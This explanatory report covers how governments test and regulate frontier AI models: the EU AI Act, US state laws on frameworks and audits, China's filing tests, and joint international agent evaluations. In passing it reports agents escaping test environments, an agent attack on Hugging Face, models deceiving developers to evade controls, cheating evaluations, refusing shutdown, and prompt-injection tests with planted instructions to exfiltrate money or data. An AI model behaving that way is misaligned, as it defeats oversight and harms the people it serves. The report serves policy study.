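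Meeting its own risk thresholds does not guarantee that a developer has complied with the law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever its own policy allows, so a company with reckless thresholds could follow its policy exactly and still break the law. The AI Office also receives reports from several developers and can compare them. If four companies treated similar evaluation results as a reason for stronger safeguards and a fifth did not, the office could ask the fifth for an explanation, test its model and require changes.

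This works only if the AI Office is willing to overrule a developer, and it has not publicly rejected any company's threshold. A company could defend itself by pointing out that the Commission approved a Code that leaves the choice of threshold to developers. The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic might not settle the matter, because they concern agents that escaped during testing and could be decided on the research exemption instead.

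## Independent audits and published test results in US state law

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish how they test their models, and Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois' law take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. As in the European Union, each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None of these laws lets a state stop a release because a model did badly on a test.

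### California's second attempt

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it picked out models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

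Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the duty to publish but dropped the ban and the audits. The law applies directly to most of the American industry because many of the companies have their headquarters in California (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very capable model and $100 million in revenue would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, but not its test results. A large developer must:

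- publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, its precautions and its use of outside evaluators, and then follow it
- publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally

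Leading developers already published much of this in the system cards for their models, and the law accepts those cards as meeting the requirement. The law's main effect is therefore to stop companies from abandoning the practice when a result is embarrassing. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

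A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If a gang used the invented model Heron to attack a water company, the attack might fall outside this definition because people were directing the model.

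The duty to report incidents is narrow too. It is unclear whether it covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which is not known to have injured anyone. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to elicit it. That exception might not apply here because OpenAI was testing for hacking skills, but someone would still have to show that the agents had deceived the company.

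### New York and the size of the fines

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began as a tougher bill. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the act's text with one close to California's.

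Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by California and New York as identical, but the wording of the two laws differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds and tests, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act, so it could use that wording against a vague framework.

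| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
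| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their fines are much smaller than the European Union's. A company with a turnover of $20 billion would pay at most 0.015% of it for a repeated violation, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general are probably stronger reasons to comply than the fines.

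### What an auditor examines in Illinois

Illinois adopted compulsory audits two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required them. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports. It is the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, according to another firm, Latham & Watkins.

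Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework. The auditor must describe any material departures and the reasons for them, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

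Auditors can see everything "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may make them read the material on its premises and stop them from taking notes or copies. The Act doesn't mention running the model, so an auditor who wanted to test it would have to argue that a test was necessary for checking compliance, and the developer could disagree.

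The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials normally get the same redacted copy as the public.

Someone harmed by a model could still sue a developer that passed its audit, because the Act preserves other legal duties and remedies. The state can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, and the auditor's report may supply the evidence. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to consider how legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. If companies claim privilege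 too broadly, auditors may see less of the frank internal discussion they most need.

### How a company could pass the audit and fail a test

According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the Illinois audit confirms that companies comply with their own standards. Determining whether a model is dangerous requires a new test, and its result can differ from the audit's.

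Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework to run each new model ten times on a small, unguarded network, with a budget of 10 million tokens per run. It also promises to delay the release if the model takes over the network in five or more runs. The company carries out the ten runs, and Heron takes over the network in two of them. A senior manager approves the release, and the company publishes the result. The auditor compares the records with the promises, finds that they match and reports that the company complied.

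An outside tester then gives Heron 100 million tokens per run, and the model takes over the network in eight of ten runs, well past the limit its developer set. The developer had run the test it promised and reported the results truthfully, but the test was too weak to show what the model could do. The auditor might have noticed this, since the framework must describe how the company takes account of industry best practice. But the auditor's recommendations under the Act are about compliance, and a company can comply with the Act even if its testing plan is poor.

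An audit can catch things that a new test would miss. If the developer had run Heron three times instead of ten, or a manager had overruled the limit to meet a launch date, the evidence would be in the company's records, not in the model's behaviour. An audit can also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. Its value depends on how precise the framework is. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to delay release after five successes, but can hardly find a breach if the company wrote only that it "may consider" a pause, as many did after the Seoul summit.

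### California's rules for auditors

California has set rules for auditors without requiring any frontier developer to hire one. Newsom signed two bills on this on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of quality (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. Applicants must show their technical skill, methods and how they manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

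Earlier drafts went further than the final law. A 2025 version would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. A later one would have set up a state commission to write both minimum standards and tougher "advanced safety" standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can show the jury a good audit but the injured person can still argue that it missed the problem. This compromise seems sensible, because full protection would have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient auditor.

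AB 1405 is compulsory, but for auditors. From January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without first joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the main conditions:

- Auditors may not examine their own work, including assessments that they designed or carried out for the company.
- They may not assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.
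- Reports must list what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence.
- Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years.

The third condition could be the most useful to readers, because a clean report means little if the company withheld many of the records. Registration does not amount to approval, and the state must say so on its website. In Illinois, no public body approves auditors in advance. The developer chooses one and must be able to defend the choice.

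### Who pays and who is qualified

In all these schemes the developer can pay its own auditor. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payment that depends on the result, and Illinois also bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent open bribes, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract is still under pressure to please the developer. The Illinois Act doesn't require a developer to change auditors or explain why it dropped one.

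Illinois could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditors itself and charging the developers. It already bills them for their share of the cost of running the Act, so it could collect the money the same way. State officials would then have to judge the auditors' technical skill, which could be difficult for an emergency management agency.

Auditors may also hope for a job at the company they audit. An early version of AB 1405 barred them from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bans them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could give a company a favourable report and apply to work there soon afterwards.

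There is no official count of qualified auditors, and California's register won't exist until a year after the first Illinois audits are due. Auditors need to know how to check a company's controls, as accountancy firms do, and how to test models, as groups such as METR do, but few organisations have both skills. Illinois lets an audit firm hire technical experts under contract, and California lets licensed accountants follow their profession's independence rules instead of those in AB 1405. Both provisions make it easier for the large accountancy firms to enter the market.

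The ban on auditing one's own work makes the shortage of auditors worse. For example, METR could not audit an assessment in California if it had helped test the model before release. The ban is right in principle, but it can exclude some of the most experienced people. However, few companies both train models above the threshold and earn more than $500 million a year, so Illinois may need only about a dozen audits in the first year. The companies that signed the White House accord will be hiring from the same small pool sooner.

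The Business Software Alliance argues that California is setting up an auditing system before the supporting infrastructure exists, according to MLex (2026). This is a reason to expect uneven early audits, but not necessarily a reason to wait, because firms have little incentive to train auditors until someone is required to hire them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access that no state law requires. In his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators with an employee's access could have asked Heron's developer why it stopped at 10 million tokens, and perhaps run the larger test themselves before launch.

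Unlike the Illinois audit, these arrangements depend on the company's consent, but state law could make that consent harder to withdraw. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses outside evaluators, and to follow the framework. If Anthropic put its pledge in the framework and then denied the evaluators access, California could fine it. Anthropic could amend the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

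### Whether Washington will override the states

Trump's December 2025 order to challenge state AI laws cannot overturn them; that requires a court ruling or an act of Congress. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring considers federal legislation unlikely in the near term and says the three states have in effect created a national standard.

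The closest federal equivalent is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It would require transparency and outside audits nationwide, and would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas or in incident reporting. MLex reported on 10 September that the bill had not advanced.

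OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois and California bills but would prefer a federal standard, as would Newsom. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that Congress could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. One set of rules would also spare developers several audits of the same framework. But states would lose the freedom to go further, as Illinois did when it added audits to a bill modelled largely on California's.

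Illinois lets developers comply with a suitable federal law or guidance document instead of its own Act. The federal law or guidance must require outside audits at least roughly as strict as the state's, so a rule that required only disclosure would not qualify. Congress could still override that condition. Until it does, other states are likely to add their own rules. Virginia and Connecticut have already set up working groups and pilot programmes on auditing and independent verification.

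## Testing rules in China, South Korea, Japan and other countries

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it, send the authorities the results and let them try it. Britain, the United States and the European Union don't require this kind of approval. The Chinese tests mainly check whether the chatbot says anything forbidden, but officials have also begun to worry about hacking and losing control of AI. South Korea's new law requires developers of the largest models to manage the risks of those models, while Japan relies mostly on guidance.

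### How a service gets approved in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates generative AI and also polices what people publish online. Since August 2023, its rules have required a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the rules cover almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public. Research and tools that a company provides only to its own staff are generally exempt, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*.

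The CAC has published little about how the filing works. A pseudonymous analyst, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the procedure together from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024:

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model and writes a report. It submits this with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
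3. It opens test accounts for the CAC's provincial office, so that officials can try the model before the public does.
4. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. The CAC adds the service to its public list.

The lawyers disagreed about who did the testing. Some said that provincial offices ran their own tests, others said that the offices only forwarded the documents to Beijing, and some had heard that the CAC paid outside agencies to do the testing. The procedure was changing quickly, so some details may be out of date.

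An app that calls a model already on the list needs only a simpler registration with the local office. A company that trains its own model, or substantially retrains another company's, normally needs the full filing. The published rules set no numerical threshold for substantial retraining.

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 apps had registered, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). People's Daily Online's *中国、611種類の生成AIサービスが届出を完了* (2025) put the number of filed services a year earlier at 611. Foreign companies also file. Apple completed the procedure for Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026).

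The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) doesn't publish a list of models that fail. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can always adjust its model and try again. A company could spend months adjusting and retrying without the public hearing of it.

### What the tests contain

The detailed tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks. Eight concern national security, separatism, pornography and other content that the state forbids, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover harm to individuals' rights, business violations such as stealing trade secrets, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

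The developer writes three sets of questions and updates them at least once a month:

- At least 2,000 general questions covering all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20.
- At least 500 questions that the model must refuse, covering the same 17 risks.
- At least 500 questions that the model must answer. They deal with subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health.

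Because of the third set, a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all. The model has to discuss Chinese history without saying anything that would count against it in the general test.

Testers then draw random samples. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 general questions, and software judges the answers to at least 1,000. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Testers also ask the model at least 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

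An invented chatbot might need three attempts:

| Test | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, judged by people | At least 900 | 931 | 934 | 933 |
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, judged by software | At least 900 | 918 | 921 | 920 |
| Refusals of 300 forbidden questions | At least 285 | 290 | 283 | 288 |
| Refusals of 300 permitted questions | At most 15 | 24 | 11 | 13 |
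| Result | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The chatbot first fails because it is too cautious, refusing 8% of the permitted questions. Its developer retrains it to refuse less, and it then fails because it answers two more forbidden questions than the standard allows. A good score on one test can't make up for a bad score on another. The standard also requires the developer to show, among other things, that it has measures to keep answers accurate and that it labels generated images and videos properly.

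The 90% pass rate is less lenient than it may look for a government that censors so much, because the standard applies it to the model's raw output, before the service's filters remove anything. Those filters include a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the developer must update every week. The standard is stricter for training data, where people check a sample of at least 4,000 items and at least 96% must be acceptable.

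The regulator may also want better results than the standard requires. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to reach 97% on the forbidden questions. The invented chatbot's third attempt, at 96%, would fall short of that. NetEase also recommends 5,000 to 10,000 general questions. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of 20,000 to 70,000 questions and says the safety report runs to more than 100 pages. A five-person start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba, so sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to help with the tests.

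### How much a pass proves

The developer writes the questions, runs the tests and marks the answers. It may hire an outside tester, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that almost nobody did. A model can also pass by chance. One that would refuse 93% of forbidden questions in the long run should fail, but on 300 questions drawn from a large set it would pass about one time in ten. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, which would inflate the score if the same questions were used both times.

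The officials' own tests are the more important check because the developer doesn't control the questions. No outsider knows exactly what those tests contain, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus on forbidden content.

The standard's tests are also fairly undemanding. Testers ask the model questions and count the answers, but they don't have to try jailbreaks, as Bit Wise pointed out about the 2024 draft. The final version uses the same method. It tells developers to watch for attacks once the service is running, which is useful but doesn't show before launch whether an attack would work.

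Scholars disagree about whether China has a licensing system. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators treat registration as a licence, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. The evidence supports Sheehan's view for a new public chatbot, since officials can test it before launch and keep asking for changes. Zhang's description better fits an app built on an approved model.

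Companies can ignore the rules, but the risk of getting caught has grown. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, and failure to file was among its first targets. Mondaq reports that officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in the first phase. That total covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how many had skipped the tests.

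### Hacking, weapons and loss of control

The 31 risks do not include helping somebody build a biological weapon or a model copying itself to another computer. A technical document from February 2024 had told developers to pay attention to such dangers, along with malware and deception, but the draft standard dropped the passage three months later and the final standard did not restore it. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as a failure under "other illegal content", but a chatbot could give nine such answers in 1,000 and still pass if the rest were harmless, because the standard counts every bad answer equally. The standard also doesn't require testers to check whether the instructions would work.

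Chinese policy documents go further than the country's tests in addressing the risk that people lose control of AI. In September 2024, the standards body TC260 issued a framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times) reports that the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body.

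The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that models are beginning to improve themselves. It has annexes on grading risks and managing AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean opinion column, says the framework grades risks on five levels and discusses models that cheated on evaluations or refused to shut down. The framework is guidance, but the column says such frameworks shape national standards and then rules for particular industries. A danger listed in the framework may therefore be covered by a compulsory test some years later.

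State-backed institutes have started to build tests for these dangers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 in February 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China says the update puts much more emphasis on frontier risks than the original, which covered content, resistance to attack and safety in use. An earlier issue reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had tested coding models and found that most had weak safeguards against misuse for hacking. The same think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

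Outside the filing system, some Chinese researchers now test for a wider range of risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between models. They define "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as unacceptable outcomes. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes how Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, monitors models from 15 developers, including American ones, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not.

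None of these tests is known to decide whether the CAC accepts a filing. That could change first for AI agents. A May 2026 policy named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. By contrast, GB/T 45654 is formally only recommended, although companies that want approval have good reason to follow it. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 separately proposed standards that would include security testing for agents.

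In July 2026 the Chinese authorities also started work on a new safety benchmark for AI models. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) lists leaked data and invented answers among the problems the benchmark should address. Those are ordinary product faults, so a state benchmark will not necessarily test for the dangers that worry Britain's AI Security Institute.

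### Export rules that depend on test results

In October 2026, China proposed its clearest use of capability tests in a draft list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would ban exports of AI with a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself. It would exempt technology already in the public domain, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

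Other frontier models would need a licence if they had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, or ranked in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard. The top ten could change every week, and there are several leaderboards to choose from.

If the government adopts the draft, someone will have to measure how well a model can hack before its developer can sell it abroad. The developer would have a reason to want a low score, as under the EU's law. The rule would also protect foreigners more than Chinese users, because a model too dangerous to export could still be offered in China if its answers passed the content tests.

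The ministries allowed a month for comments. A requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies in advance applied immediately and lasts until the final list takes effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model than exporting a metal ingot. This matters for Chinese developers because many of them publish their models for anyone to download.

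### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold and the same as California's. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The developer doesn't need the ministry's approval to launch the model.

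A model falls under these duties only if it meets the computing power threshold, uses the most advanced technology and poses a serious and widespread risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met all the conditions. That may soon change. Colville estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the model may already meet the computing power condition.

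South Korea's penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the earliest a fine could come is January 2027.

A separate part of the Act covers AI used in ten "high-impact" areas, including energy, health care, nuclear power, hiring and lending. Companies can ask the ministry whether their system counts as high-impact, but it had received only about ten requests by September, OhmyNews reports. The column's complaint that South Korea regulates AI only by where people use it leaves out the duties for the largest models, though those duties have had little effect if no model is covered.

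South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute. The Act gives it a legal basis for studying risks and developing evaluation methods, but the ministry enforces the law. OhmyNews says the institute has been working with Singapore on principles for managing the risks of AI agents. If the ministry has to judge whether a developer assessed a model properly, the institute is the obvious source of help.

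### Japan's guidance

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. Its best-known work is two guides published that September. One lists ten things to evaluate in an AI system, including harmful output, false information, fairness, privacy and security. The other explains how to organise a red-team exercise, from choosing the attackers to reporting their findings.

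In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI. The law doesn't require anyone to test a model before release. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can advise companies or ask them for information. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the law contains no fines for those that don't.

The guides may still affect what companies do. A hospital buying a chatbot could sign a contract requiring the supplier to test for all ten items, and a court could enforce it. But the hospital would have to know enough to ask for the tests. A guide written for many kinds of AI system also can't set the standard a frontier model should meet on a hacking test.

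### Singapore, Canada, India and Australia

Singapore has concentrated on testing AI products in the form people use. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation and media regulator paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. They used the results to write a starter kit that gives advice on testing such products but does not set rules. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at a university, also hosts *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists research that needs doing on evaluation, loss of control and secure places to run tests.

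The other three institutes are easier to describe by their plans than by their results:

- Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It pays for research and has tested AI agents jointly with other governments.
- India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. Their projects include detecting deepfakes and reducing bias.
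- Australia announced its institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million. Its tasks include testing new models and telling ministers where the law needs to change.

An institute's budget and list of projects show that it exists, but not that a minister has changed a decision because of its findings. British ministers arguably did so when they cited test results in their letter to businesses.

### Who can test a frontier model

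Of these countries, China has the strongest power to see a model before release, but only if the developer wants to offer it to the Chinese public, which excludes American models that their developers keep from Chinese users. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten the country's infrastructure. Chinese testers are unlikely to get either model from its developer, so they probably have to judge the threat from what American and British testers publish.

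The smaller institutes also need the developer's consent to test anything beyond the public version of an American model, and they have less money. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, an institute in Tokyo or Seoul had no more access to it than the one in London. South Korea's Act would not have solved this, because it relies on results that the developer sends.

Open-weight models are the exception. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of its test environment in August when Britain's institute tested it. Any of these institutes could run the same test if it had the computers and staff. Since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, a small institute may find it easier to investigate a Chinese model than one from an allied country.

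## Shared testing and standards between governments

Most governments can't test a frontier model before its release, because they lack the access, the specialists or the computers. They would benefit from being able to rely on another government's results. Nine countries and the European Union have been testing models together since 2024 to work out how to make that possible. They have agreed on general principles and on a method for simple automated tests, but no known agreement obliges any of them to accept another's findings.

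### Why one set of tests would help

A good test takes a lot of work to build but often costs little to run. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months on the Zero Energy cyber range, but a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A small institute could save years of work by borrowing other institutes' tests or using their results.

Shared testing would also benefit developers. If ten governments each wanted an unreleased model for three weeks, testing it one after another would take 30 weeks. If they all tested it at once, the developer would have to support ten teams and guard against leaks from each. Scale AI, a company that sells testing to developers, made an agreement with the American institute under which developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes abroad. Scale AI would profit from such a system, but the system would also spare developers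 a lot of repeated work.

### The network and its change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. At the launch, delegates pledged $11 million for research on protecting people from deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

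In late 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the network's coordinator.

The new name dropped "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The new name probably made membership easier for the Trump administration to defend, since measurement is the traditional work of NIST, the American institute's parent agency. The United States had not taken part in the joint tests of July 2025, but it stayed in the network and published the members' points of agreement itself in 2026.

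The change also fits a narrower ambition for the network. Before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members seek consensus on developers' safety frameworks. Since then, members have issued guidance on how to run a test, but not on which results should count as too dangerous.

### The joint tests of AI agents

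The network has published results from three joint testing exercises. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an openly available Llama model (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*). In early 2025, members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English and nine other languages, and published the scores without saying which model earned which (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026).

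The largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

For the fraud and leak tests, Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as creating a fake identity. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an instruction to send somebody the user's money or data. In a third group, the agent could easily make a mistake by accident, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated. People who spoke each language then read what the agents had done and marked it as a pass or a fail.

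| Pass rate | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Average of all nine languages | 46% | 23% |

These figures also count harmless tasks that an agent refused or couldn't complete as failures, so they don't mean that Model A did something harmful in more than half its tasks. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Weak skills could also make a model look safe. Model B leaked less in Farsi than in English, but Canada's testers thought this was because it was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

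The comparison between languages is also partly a comparison between institutes, because most institutes marked their own languages and they were not equally strict. Some annotators chose pass or fail even in doubtful cases, while others marked those cases as impossible to assess. Model A's English score was 57.1% in Canada's analysis and 60% in France's. One possible explanation is that France's analysis left out eight tasks as impossible to assess, since 89 passes is 57.1% of 156 tasks and 60% of 148. With so few tasks, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

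Using an AI model to mark every language would make the marking more uniform, but not necessarily more accurate. The two models that Singapore tried as judges disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than the annotators, but were stricter in Mandarin.

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each. All three institutes started with the same settings, then each changed different ones. This was a good way to learn which settings matter, but it gives little direct evidence of whether two institutes would get the same score on the same test.

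The choice of puzzles affected the results most. The better model solved about two-thirds of the easier set and a tenth of the harder one. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped, although AISI later found that stronger models need far more tokens on long tasks.

Small mistakes in the tests also affected the scores. One puzzle's instructions gave the filename as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a file that the testers could open in a web browser but the agent could not reach from the test computer. If one institute fixed such faults and another didn't, they would report different abilities for the same model.

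### Who can repeat a test

A government that can't repeat a test has to trust the reported result. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied the records of all three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks in 2025, on dangers such as phishing, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

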